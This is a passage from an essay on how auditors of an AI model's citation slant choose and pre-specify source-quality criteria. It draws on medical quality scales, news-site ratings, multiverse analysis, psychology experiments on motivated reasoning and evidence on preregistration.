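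Even a single checklist can be scored in different ways. In *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005) applied a 14-question checklist to 28 studies of ultrasound as a test for a urinary condition in children. They kept the answers fixed and compared five ways of assigning points. The first weighted every question equally, and the second did the same but gave half marks for "unclear". The third weighted questions by type, the fourth by the strength of published evidence that each one mattered, and the fifth by one author's opinion.

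For standard ultrasound, better studies appeared to find the test less accurate under three of the schemes, while the other two showed no apparent difference. For ultrasound with a contrast agent, better studies appeared to find the test more accurate under four schemes. The opposite appeared true under the scheme with half marks, which gave credit to studies whose reports were too vague to judge. An auditor faces the same choice when deciding how to score a website with no named author or no rating, and can easily mistake it for a technicality.

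These reversals were mostly within the margin of error. Whiting and colleagues had only 12 studies of one kind and 16 of the other, and the five schemes ranked them in broadly similar orders. The schemes disagreed mostly about studies of middling quality, where a small change in points moves a study across the cutoff. The researchers also couldn't tell which scheme was right, because there is no independent measure of quality to test them against. There is no such measure for sources on a political question either.

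Medicine's main response has been to stop adding up scores. Lundh and Gøtzsche (2008), in *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias*, examined the advice of 50 groups that oversee reviews for Cochrane, the largest producer of systematic reviews. Forty-one told reviewers to assess each aspect of quality separately, and nine recommended a scale. A total score can hide serious faults. On one 11-item scale for back pain research, a trial could get the six points it needed to be acceptable without blinding and without concealing from recruiters which treatment the next patient would receive. These are the two best-documented safeguards against bias. Two faults that push results in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total.

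An auditor could follow this advice by reporting the slant separately for peer review, named authorship and corrections policies. That would remove the arbitrary weights, but someone would still have to decide which aspects to report. The checklists that Cochrane groups had written themselves ranged from 4 to 23 items. Protogerou and Hagger found a similar range, from 5 to 23 criteria, in ten reviews of psychological surveys. Two of the reviews used criteria devised for the occasion, and the source of the criteria was not explained in a third. They also cite an earlier count of 193 tools for appraising studies in the health and social sciences.

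A dispute over electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), a treatment for severe depression, shows how such freedom affects trust. Read and colleagues rated the trials that compare ECT with a sham procedure, using a scale that combined parts of a Cochrane tool with items of their own. *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base for ECT in depression* accuses them of using an unvalidated scale that inflates the number of poor ratings. It objects that the scale gave an item on patients' own ratings the same weight as randomisation and treated missing information as a failure. A dated record of the scale could have addressed any suspicion that Read and colleagues had fitted it to the trials, but not the objection to its weights.

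### Agreement among raters of news sites

The medical scales disagreed so much partly because they measured different things. Organisations that rate news sites may have more in common. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 websites, including those of NewsGuard, MBFC and a group of professional fact-checkers. Every pair of sets was positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.86, even though the raters used different methods and looked at different qualities, such as trust, transparency and lack of bias.

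This is the strongest evidence that the choice of criterion matters less than the invented examples suggest. If most pairs of defensible criteria agreed as well as the best of these pairs, the correlated column of the selection model would be the realistic one. A developer who picked the most convenient of 20 criteria would then reduce the measured slant from 10 points to about 5, which would be a serious distortion but would not hide the slant entirely. The comparison is loose, however, because the model correlates estimates of slant, whereas Lin and colleagues correlated the scores of websites.

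The raters also agree on order much better than on where to draw a line. NewsGuard treats a score below 60 out of 100 as failing basic standards. When Lin and colleagues put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same line to each, 80 per cent of the sites rated by the fact-checkers fell below it. Only 29 per cent of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company that scores news outlets, did so. Part of this difference arises because the two groups rated different sites, and the fact-checkers' list of 60 contained many poor ones. But the same outlets also got different scores:

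| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With a pass mark of 0.60, the progressive site Common Dreams passes under MBFC's ratings and Fox News fails, both pass under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, and neither passes under the fact-checkers'. An auditor whose baseline contained many articles from outlets like these could get three different expected shares from three reputable raters. But the New York Times and Breitbart each get the same result under all three sets of ratings.

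Lin and colleagues combined ratings into a single score for every site, which reduces the influence of any one rater. An auditor must still choose a cutoff. Yang used 0.5. On Lin and colleagues' scale, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 would exclude Fox News (0.53), Common Dreams (0.54) and MSNBC (0.59). Ranking the sites and accepting the top half would avoid the problem of incompatible scales, but Whiting and colleagues split their studies at the median and still got conflicting results.

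Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, tested how much such differences change a finding. They paired each of five lists of fake-news sites with each of three lists of traditional news sites, and applied all 15 pairings to the same tweets about the 2016 US presidential candidates. Fake news made up from about 2 to about 40 per cent of the news links, depending on the pairing. Most of the difference came from sites with a mixed record for accuracy, which some lists included and others left out. Only 5.7 per cent of the fake-news sites appeared on all five lists.

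Comparisons within the data varied less from pairing to pairing than the totals did. Under every pairing, fake news increased during the general election campaign, and fake-news sites gave more of their coverage to Hillary Clinton's emails than traditional sites did. But after a campaign scandal, the share of fake news rose under one pairing and fell under another.

Adjusted slant also compares the cited documents with a baseline, and the auditor applies the same criterion to both. A rater who is equally harsh on all sources will therefore change the result little. The result moves only when criteria differ in how they treat the two sides. Bozarth and colleagues found that, for four of the five fake-news lists, a site's politics did not predict whether it was included, which is somewhat reassuring. Conservative sites were more likely to appear on the fifth. It is hard to say whether that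 reflects the sites' conduct or the compilers' politics. If a source's stance influenced its rating, fixing the criterion before the audit does not remove that bias.

A more basic reason not to rely too heavily on agreement among news raters is that they all judge whole outlets, and for broadly similar qualities. A developer answering a charge of slant can choose between different kinds of standard, such as peer review, first-hand data, official status or an outlet's reputation. The two documents that differ most under these standards might come from the same newspaper. The medical scales range from three items on trial design to dozens on topics from consent to statistics, so they may be a better guide to how far such standards diverge.

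### Reporting every result

The main alternative to pre-specification is multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in psychology. Researchers list the decisions they could reasonably have made differently and run the analysis under every combination of those choices.

For the hundred documents, an auditor might list five quality criteria, three pass marks for each, two ways to treat documents without a rating, and two ways to weight the bands. That gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 results. If all 60 lay between 20 and 30 points towards A, it would hardly matter who had chosen the standard or when, because no choice on the list would clear the assistant of slant. If all 60 were close to zero, the developer's reply would be just as secure. In either case, the auditor could calculate the results after seeing how the documents divide and still persuade a sceptic who accepted the list.

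*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* already does this on a small scale. It classifies websites with both NewsGuard's and MBFC's ratings so that its results do not depend on one organisation's definition of unreliable. Using two similar raters is a weak test of robustness, but it is better than using only one.

A multiverse analysis can also be more accurate than a single pre-specified criterion. In the selection model, a criterion fixed in advance is right on average but typically misses by 6 points. The average of 20 criteria typically misses by 1.3 points if the criteria are independent, but by 5.4 points if they have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging does not cancel the errors that criteria share, so results that fall within a narrow band can still be wrong.

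When the results disagree, the method shows that the answer depends on the standard and can identify which decisions matter most, but it can't determine which standard is right. If the results ranged from 0 to 35 points, both parties could go on claiming what they claimed before. Counting the results on each side would not resolve the dispute either. If 45 of the 60 combinations showed a slant, that would not make a slant 75 per cent likely, because somebody chose the combinations rather than sampling them at random.

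Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, show how much depends on that list. They trained 61,440 versions of a model to predict which Americans have public health insurance, then evaluated each version's racial fairness in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in how they grouped people by race, whether they left out certain racial groups, and which part of the population they tested. The fairness score compares error rates across racial groups and runs from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1. Each version's predictions stayed the same across evaluations, but for 94.5 per cent of versions the score varied by 0.9 or more. One version with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full test data with each racial group counted separately, and 0 under another of the 28 methods.

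Those figures show what a dishonest evaluator could achieve. They are weaker evidence of how far honest evaluators would differ, because Simson and colleagues deliberately included practices they advise against. They strongly discourage leaving out racial groups, and they call testing on only part of the population undesirable, though sometimes unavoidable. Without those options, only 2 of the 28 methods remain, so the number of methods the study could report on depends on which practices the researchers were willing to call defensible.

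Both parties to a dispute over citations could exploit this. A developer could pad the list with variants of the criterion that clears the assistant. The three criteria in the earlier table give 0, 25 and 35 points, with a median of 25. Adding four variants of the peer-review rule, each giving zero, lowers the median to zero. The developer could instead add a few poor criteria with extreme results and say the evidence is inconclusive. A critic could pad the list in the other direction, or leave out peer review on the ground that it doesn't suit policy questions.

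Pooling other people's ratings still requires criteria for choosing the raters. The fact-checking group Science Feedback had to set such criteria for its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which combine several organisations' ratings of websites. One criterion is that a rater must have explicitly committed to non-partisanship, with no available evidence that it has broken that commitment. This is sensible, but conservative and progressive critics may well disagree about which raters qualify.

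As with a single criterion, the auditor therefore needs to publish the list of criteria before seeing how the documents divide. Otherwise, readers have to ask why each criterion was included and which ones were left out. If the auditor also states in advance how much agreement would count as a clear result, the multiverse analysis becomes a form of pre-specification. This takes more work than fixing one criterion, but the audit doesn't depend entirely on having chosen the right one.

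## Do people bend quality standards once they know which side benefits?

A developer or critic can greatly change the measured slant by trying many criteria and keeping the most convenient one, but that doesn't show that people do this. Psychologists have studied the question by asking people to judge scientific studies and job applicants rather than news sources. In the most useful experiments, some people chose a standard before they knew which side it would help, and others chose one afterwards.

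The classic experiment on how people judge evidence is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). As Tierney, Hardy and colleagues describe in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), people with strong opinions about the death penalty read about studies of whether it deters crime. Some studies compared measurements from before and after a change, while others were correlational. The experimenters randomly paired methods with conclusions. Participants' ratings of a study's quality depended on whether they agreed with its conclusion, not on its method.

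The random pairing meant that each method supported deterrence for some participants and contradicted it for others, so a real difference in quality could not explain the ratings. If the before-and-after studies had always supported deterrence, supporters of the death penalty could have preferred them on merit. An audit of real documents lacks this safeguard, and one side's documents may really be better, so an auditor who rates them higher may be biased or may be right.

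The experiment also doesn't show how participants would have rated the methods without knowing the results. Later experiments added that comparison.

### Hiring criteria that depend on the applicant

A biased judge can misread the evidence, for example by rating a man as tougher than a woman with the same record, or can read it correctly but change which qualities matter. *Constructed criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these two biases.

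In the first experiment, participants evaluated an applicant for the job of police chief. Some read about a streetwise applicant, who had spent 15 years as an officer in the town but had only a two-year college degree. Others read about an educated applicant, who had a law degree and 20 years as an administrator but had spent only three years on the street. The researchers also varied whether the applicant was a man or a woman.

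Participants described male and female applicants the same way, but the applicant's gender changed what they thought the job required. They gave more weight to street experience when a male applicant had it, and more weight to education when a male applicant had that instead. They did not adjust the requirements to suit a female applicant.

A developer could do the same by scoring every document accurately and deciding only afterwards that peer review is what matters.

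In their third experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen asked some people to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. Men preferred the male applicant unless they had made this commitment. Tierney and colleagues point out that the original samples were small, but if the result were secure, it would come close to directly showing what pre-specification is supposed to do.

They planned to recruit 3,000 American adults through an online survey firm for their own, much larger replication. If they reached that number and half were men, the margin of error on the men's preference would be about 0.1 standard deviations. With 100 participants, it would be about 0.55.

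The replication did not reproduce the original pattern. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Male participants slightly preferred the female applicant, by 0.13 standard deviations, while women had no consistent preference. Some effects were reversed. In the original study, people who shifted their criteria in favour of men tended to see themselves as especially objective. In the replication, people who saw themselves as objective tended to adopt criteria that favoured women. This could mean people bend their standards towards whatever preference they currently hold. But the researchers tested 24 effects, so about one would probably appear significant by chance even if none were real.

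The replication did not retest commitment. In its preregistered design, every participant learned the applicant's gender before rating the importance of the criteria. The researchers varied the applicant's gender and credentials and gave participants short tasks beforehand. Some tasks brought gender stereotypes to mind, and others made participants feel objective or threatened their self-image. The replication therefore doesn't show that commitment fails, but there was no preference for men in its larger sample for commitment to remove.

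The replication may have failed because the original result was a fluke, because attitudes had changed in the 15 years between the studies, or because the added tasks affected the answers. Tierney and colleagues give most weight to the possibility that participants who were familiar with research guessed the study's purpose and avoided appearing sexist. People who had taken part in a similar study before did tend to favour women. Hostility to the original work is an unlikely explanation, because Uhlmann co-wrote both papers.

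If Tierney and colleagues are right about the participants, the replication suggests a different risk. An auditor who expects accusations of bias might overcompensate by choosing a criterion that favors the side they disagree with. That criterion would be no more trustworthy than a self-serving one. Fixing the criterion before anyone knows how the documents divide would guard against both kinds of bias. But the hiring experiments are now poor evidence that people reliably shift standards to suit a group they prefer.

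### Committing to a method before seeing its results

Ebersole's doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), better supports the case for commitment. It reports a series of experiments, and Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data from the sixth. That experiment had 1,514 participants from the general public, with an average age of 51, and about two-thirds were women.

The participants read about two supposed scientific studies of whether day care is as good for children as care at home. One used random assignment, and the other used statistical matching, which compares groups that are similar on measured characteristics. The studies reached opposite conclusions, and the researchers varied which method supported which side. Participants rated how convincing each study was and how good its method was, then gave their own view of home care and day care.

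Ebersole required some participants to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results. Participants who had not committed in this way gave better ratings to whichever study supported their prior belief in home care or day care, the same pattern that Lord, Ross and Lepper found. Among those who had committed, Ebersole found no relation between prior beliefs and evaluations of the evidence.

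Part of this result follows from the design, because people who judge a method without knowing its result cannot mark it down for giving an answer they dislike. It is more informative that people who had committed changed their beliefs about child care more than people who had not. After endorsing a method, they could still have dismissed it when they saw its result, or accepted the result and kept their old opinion. The analysis plan therefore tests the effect of commitment on participants' final beliefs.

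On the whole, Ebersole's participants did not discard their earlier judgement, and a preregistered audit needs people to behave this way. Writing down a quality criterion in advance guarantees that the result did not influence the criterion, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept the result. A developer who agreed to a peer-review criterion could still call it inappropriate once it showed a slant.

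The size of the benefit is less clear than its direction. Tierney and colleagues say in one place that the effect of prior beliefs was eliminated and in another that it was attenuated. A relation too weak to detect may still exist. The experiment also covers only one topic and two research methods, and most of its participants probably had no settled opinion about statistical matching. Professional auditors may have firmer standards and bend them less. But the 25 scales for rating the quality of clinical trials show that experts can hold firm standards that conflict.

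A more important difference for audits is that Ebersole's participants could not guess which side a method would help, because the materials paired methods and results at random. A developer who knows the research on meat consumption may already know which side has more peer-reviewed papers. That developer can commit to criteria in advance and still choose them with the outcome in mind, so a dated record offers weaker protection than the experiment suggests.

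Ebersole's earlier experiments bear on why the record should be written down. Participants predicted their scores on a difficult anagram task either before or after doing it. Those who "predicted" afterwards gave figures closer to their actual scores and changed their opinion of their own verbal ability less. Further experiments suggested that people learned more when they predicted in advance because the gap between prediction and outcome was larger, and not because they misremembered how they had first rated their ability.

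An auditor could make the same mistake in good faith. Once the documents are sorted, peer review may feel like the criterion the auditor always had in mind. *Preregistration Revolution* (2017), which argues for preregistration in science, lists hindsight bias as one reason researchers confuse predictions with explanations they thought of later.

### Belief and desire

Accusations of slant are often about motive. A critic may say that a developer invented a quality standard to protect its product, and a developer may say that an auditor wanted a scandal. Experiments like the one on the death penalty cannot test such claims. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of already believing it.

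Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied people who expected to have children and believed that home care is better than day care, but intended to use day care, perhaps because of their careers. These people hoped their belief was wrong, and they favoured whichever research method suggested that day care does no harm. Their hopes influenced their judgement of the methods more than their beliefs did, which supports the idea that people bend standards to reach conclusions they like.

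Tierney and colleagues looked for the same effect in Ebersole's data and found the opposite. People who thought home care was better but intended to use day care gave higher ratings to the methods that supported home care. They judged the research by what they already believed, even though the conclusion was unwelcome. This test used only the uncommitted participants who thought home care was better, so its sample was far smaller than 1,514 people, though still much larger than the original one.

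Tierney and colleagues also compared people who were already parents with people who intended to be, and found no difference between the groups. Those who had already put their children in day care should have bent standards more than those who were only planning to if people do so to justify their own decisions, and less if high stakes make people more careful.

They wrote the plan for these comparisons after one of them, Ebersole, had collected the data. *Preregistration Revolution* accepts that researchers must sometimes register an analysis of existing data, but treats this as short of the ideal. It is weaker protection because someone who has already worked with a dataset may have an idea of what it contains. However, the result was unwelcome to at least one author, because Uhlmann had also helped write the 2011 study.

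These findings weaken the charge of bad faith. A developer's employees who sincerely think side A is right may find side B's papers unconvincing for that reason alone, and might do so even if their employer had nothing to gain. A standard that suits the developer is therefore not proof that anyone was protecting a product, although the standard may still be biased.

If belief can bend people's standards as desire does, excluding anyone with a financial or political interest in the result isn't enough. An academic with no stake in any AI company could then be as unreliable as a company's own staff. Almost anyone who knows enough about a disputed question to judge its sources will have an opinion about it.

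The evidence does not rule out wishful thinking in companies. An intention to use day care is an indirect measure of what someone hopes is true, and Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and desires are hard to measure. A parent's stake in a study of child care also differs from a company's stake in avoiding a public accusation of bias.

The experiment also doesn't show that commitment restrains wishful thinking, because it found no wishful thinking. Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment appeared to show this effect, but the preference that commitment removed there did not reappear in the larger sample. For people with a strong interest in the outcome, the argument for commitment therefore rests mostly on logic. Someone who doesn't know which side a standard will help cannot bend it towards that side, whether because of what they believe or what they want.

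### Is it reasonable to doubt a source because of its conclusion?

People may be doing nothing wrong if they rate evidence by their beliefs rather than their wishes. Someone whose thermometer shows 45 degrees on a snowy day should suspect the thermometer. By the same reasoning, a study that reaches an implausible conclusion is more likely to contain a mistake. Tierney and colleagues note that other psychologists have defended this kind of judgement as consistent with Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

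A numerical example shows that the defence can work. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that side A is right about some fact, and thinks that any given study has an even chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound one half the time. The reader then sees a study that supports side B.

There are two ways for a sound study to support B. A may be right and the study mistaken, or B may be right and the study correct. The probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An unsound study supports B with probability 0.5. Because the reader started with even odds, the probability that this study is sound is now

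0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5) = 26 per cent.

The same calculation for a study that supports A gives 62 per cent. Even if the two studies used identical methods, the reader makes no error by rating one more than twice as highly as the other. So the ratings in the 1979 experiment do not prove that the participants were irrational.

The defence holds only if a reader who doubts the study still learns something from it. In this example, a study that supports B should reduce the reader's confidence in A from 90 to 79 per cent. If the reader instead marks the study down to 26 per cent and then uses that rating to decide how much to learn from it, confidence falls only to 85 per cent, because the reader has counted the same doubt twice.

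Double counting can even make balanced evidence look one-sided. If a reader who is 90 per cent confident sees two studies of equal quality, one for each side, the studies should cancel out and leave that confidence unchanged. A reader who adjusts the quality ratings before applying them will instead end up at 95 per cent.

The defence also works better for a single study than for a general standard. A surprising result from a randomised trial is a reason to suspect something went wrong in that trial, but a much weaker reason to think randomisation is a poor method. A quality criterion is a general standard, so a developer who stops valuing peer review after seeing which side it helps can't easily justify the change with Bayes' rule.

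Ebersole's results also create a problem for the defence. Given the same information, a perfectly rational reader would reach the same final opinion regardless of when they were asked about the methods. Both groups ended up with the same information about the same studies, but one changed its beliefs more, so at least one group departed from the Bayesian ideal.

The participants who committed to a method may have felt obliged to accept its result and so changed their minds too much. The question may also have made them think harder about the methods, which would be an advantage of commitment that doesn't depend on hiding the results. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that Bayes' rule cannot justify both groups' behaviour.

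Finally, a confident expectation can be wrong even when most experts share it. Tierney and colleagues asked researchers to forecast the hiring replication's results. In an analysis that was not preregistered, 184 of 194 forecasters expected male participants to discriminate against the female applicant. The average forecast was a preference of 0.36 standard deviations for the man, but the actual result was 0.13 for the woman.

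If the forecasters had judged the replication by how plausible its result was, nearly all of them would have had a reason to mark it down and to rate the original study more highly, although the original was far smaller. Their expectations had some value, since individual forecasts were positively associated with the results across all the effects. Their beliefs about gender made no difference to their accuracy, so the mistake does not seem to have come from one ideological camp. An audit team with members from both sides of a debate could share a false assumption in the same way.

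### Why an audit becomes circular

A reader may be right to discount an implausible document, but an auditor who does so in the quality ratings defeats the purpose of the audit, which is to find out whether quality explains the assistant's preference for side A. If the ratings depend on which side a document takes, a preference for side A's position could be mistaken for a preference for quality.

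In the extreme case of the hundred-document example, all 100 documents are equally good apart from their conclusions. An auditor who is 90 per cent sure that A is right, and who gives each document its Bayesian rating, would give 62 per cent to every document on side A and 26 per cent to every document on side B. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, all of side A's documents would pass and all of side B's would fail.

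The assistant cited 15 documents from side A and 5 from side B. Among the documents that pass, side A has 100 per cent of both the citations and the baseline. Among those that fail, it has none of either. The difference is zero in both groups, so the adjusted slant is zero. It would also be zero for any other split, including all 20 citations from one side, so the assistant could not fail this audit.

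An auditor who was just as sure that side B is right would reverse all the ratings and also find no slant. But this auditor would report that 15 of the 20 citations were to poor documents, while the first auditor would report that 15 were to good ones. They would disagree only because of what they believed before the audit.

In practice, stance would probably have a smaller influence that is harder to spot. Suppose 25 documents from each side would pass if the rater could not see their conclusions. A rater who sees the conclusions and gives side A the benefit of the doubt might pass 30 documents from side A and 10 from side B. The invented peer-review criterion produced the same counts, which made a 25-point slant disappear. The counts alone would not show whether side A had better documents or a sympathetic rater.

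The circularity also makes the audit useless for persuading the readers the developer needs to convince, who think side B is right. They have no reason to accept ratings that assume side A is right, though readers who already agree with side A may accept them.

On many disputed questions, moreover, Bayes' rule applies to a document's factual claims but not to its value judgments. Whether governments should restrict meat consumption depends partly on how people weigh the climate against cost and personal freedom. A document isn't more likely to contain factual errors merely because its author weighs these differently than the reader does. But its claim about how much methane cattle produce, for example, can be implausible.

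An auditor can count such errors against documents without rating them by their stance. A criterion might fail any document that misstates an official emissions figure, whichever policy it supports. The auditor would still have to judge which figures are settled, but others could examine that judgement separately. Where both parties accept a fact, as they presumably would for the shape of the Earth, a document that denies it can fail without controversy.

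An auditor who suspects that stance is affecting the ratings can run a version of the 1979 experiment. The auditor writes two versions of a document with the same author, methods and sources but opposite conclusions, and gives each rater one of them at random. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the conclusion is influencing the raters. The same test works for a language model, which can rate both versions in separate conversations. In a panel with equal numbers of raters from each side, opposite biases could cancel out, so the auditor should also compare the two versions' ratings within each group.

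## What has preregistration achieved where it has been tried?

Ebersole tested commitment on members of the public, most of whom probably had little at stake. In medicine, psychology and economics, the people committing to plans are working researchers, whose careers can depend on what they find. Preregistration has made it much easier to catch them changing their plans, but it is less clear that it has made their findings more accurate. The most promising signs come from detailed plans and from peer review before the results exist, though nobody has tested either with a randomised comparison.

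### The problem of flexible analysis

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. That figure assumes a single test, chosen beforehand. Suppose a researcher tests whether fish oil changes a measure of health in either direction, just misses significance, and then switches to a test for an effect only in the direction the data went. Switching this way doubles the rate of false positives to 10 per cent.

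Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (*False-positive psychology*, 2011) used computer simulations and two experiments to show how easily researchers can produce statistically significant results through their choices about how to collect, analyse and report data. They say a researcher is often more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to conclude correctly that there is none.

This can happen even if the researcher runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that the researcher might have chosen a different analysis if the data had been different. Rubin (2017), discussing their argument, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if the answers to it don't fit well with the rest. In another sample the answers might fit, and the researcher would keep the question and test something slightly different.

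Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, criticizes a study that the researchers had not preregistered. Even if they did not go looking for a result, they could have let the data guide which cases they excluded and which comparisons they made while still testing their original general hypothesis. Rules for excluding cases are the closest equivalent in an experiment to source quality criteria.

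An auditor can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the developer tried five defensible criteria and reported the best result. An auditor who looks over the documents first, and can tell which criterion will make the assistant look worst, can choose the result in a similar way while calculating the slant only once.

### Registry entries, analysis plans and registered reports

In 1966 the psychologist David Bakan suggested a central registry where researchers would record, before collecting data, whether they planned to run a one-sided or two-sided test. The medical registries that came later were first meant to help patients find trials to join. Few researchers used them until 2004. That year, a lawsuit accused GlaxoSmithKline of holding back trials that showed harm from an antidepressant, and a committee of medical journal editors announced that it would make registration a condition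 of publication.

A registry entry is a dated public notice that a study exists. It usually names the main outcomes, sometimes in only a few words. A pre-analysis plan also sets out how the researchers will clean the data, which variables they will use and which statistical model they will fit. Psychologists usually take "preregistration" to include such a plan, but economists do not. The American Economic Association's registry invites researchers to attach one, and about half do.

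For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before collecting data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan or justify any changes. Johnson proposed this arrangement in the European Journal of Parapsychology in 1975. *Registered Reports* (2014) presents the format as a partial remedy for a culture that gives researchers little incentive to repeat old studies or report negative results. Preregistering a plan without the journal's promise does not stop the journal from rejecting an uninteresting result or the researchers from leaving it unpublished.

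### Effects on published results

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

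Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome, which suggests that registration contributed to the drop. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have reported success, not far below the earlier rate.

But registration arrived at the same time as other changes, and the data do not isolate its effect. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. They accept that better routine care may have left new treatments less room to help, and that the institute had become more involved in running trials. They say their design does not allow causal conclusions. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, the year the law created the registry,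 so their investigators probably registered them after they had begun.

Other evidence on medical registration is mixed. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found that registration requirements at medical journals had no effect on the pattern of results near the significance cutoff. It also cites Oostrom (2022), who found that such requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of trials to favour their funder's product. Oostrom's finding is more relevant to AI developers, who would be defending their own products.

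In their own study, Brodeur and colleagues distinguished trials that were only registered from those that also had a detailed plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 articles as preregistered because the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of these also had a plan. One of their methods estimates how many times more likely a significant result is to be published than an insignificant one. A ratio of 1 would mean significance made no difference.

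| Trials | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered, all | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

Registration by itself made no visible difference. Brodeur and colleagues also looked for p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it reaches significance, by counting results just above and just below the cutoff. Among preregistered trials, the share of these results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan.

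This result is encouraging but fragile. The advantage did not appear at the looser 10 per cent cutoff. In the test of borderline results, trials with plans did better than trials that were only registered, but no better than unregistered trials. Plans may improve research, or careful economists may write plans while less careful ones file the minimum that journals require. If the second explanation is right, requiring everybody to write a plan would achieve less than the table suggests. Brodeur and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and call their analysis of plans exploratory because they had not preregistered it.

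Many of the registry entries were too vague to constrain researchers much. Brodeur and colleagues give "health outcomes" as an example of a vague outcome and the incidence of cardiac arrest as an example of a specific one. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. However, specific entries were not clearly associated with less p-hacking than vague ones, so detail about outcomes alone may not be enough to prevent it.

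Registered reports show the largest difference. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 96 per cent of ordinary psychology articles but for only 44 per cent of the hypotheses in registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time, so at least some of the gap probably reflects less selective reporting in registered reports. But some may arise because researchers choose the format when they already doubt an effect, for instance to recheck a suspicious finding. The gap also reflects both a fixed plan and guaranteed publication, and an auditor might adopt only one of them.

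In psychology more generally, comparisons of preregistered studies with others conflict. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64 per cent of preregistered publications and 79 per cent of others, and the median effect was less than half as large in the preregistered group. But that group included registered reports and consisted mostly of replications, which would lower both the share of positive results and the median effect anyway. Toth and colleagues (2021) found significant results in 48 per cent of preregistered studies and 66 per cent of others, while van den Akker and colleagues (2023) found almost no difference.

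### Undeclared changes

A plan constrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the finished paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare any change of outcome, but 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new.

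Some of these lapses were minor, and a single one was enough to count against a trial. But 13 of the trials failed to report a main outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also treated a change as correct if the authors openly declared it, whatever their reasons, so they were testing for honesty about changes rather than strict adherence to the plan.

They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected every letter they received. The New England Journal said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. The Annals of Internal Medicine suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. The registries had made the changes easy to find, but the journals that had promised to police them were often unwilling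 to do so.

Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median study found a discrepancy in the main outcomes of 31 per cent of trials. Eight of those studies also looked at whether the changes favoured significant results, and found that they did in half the trials. Goldacre and colleagues did not measure this themselves.

Social scientists are no more reliable at reporting what they planned. Brodeur and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2016), who checked published experiments against a database of the original projects. About 40 per cent left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70 per cent left out at least one outcome. In psychology, several teams, including Claesen and colleagues (2019), found that researchers who describe a study as preregistered do not always disclose departures from the plan. Some researchers fear that admitting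 a change will damage their credibility. When asked, journal editors objected more to concealment than to certain kinds of change.

### Inclusion and quality rules in systematic reviews

Systematic reviewers do nearly the same job as an auditor of citations. They search for existing documents, decide which ones qualify, rate their quality and calculate a result. They can fix the rules for these steps in a protocol and file it with PROSPERO, an international register. Before PROSPERO there was no register open to everyone, and according to *Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense* (2012), only about half of reviews reported working from a protocol.

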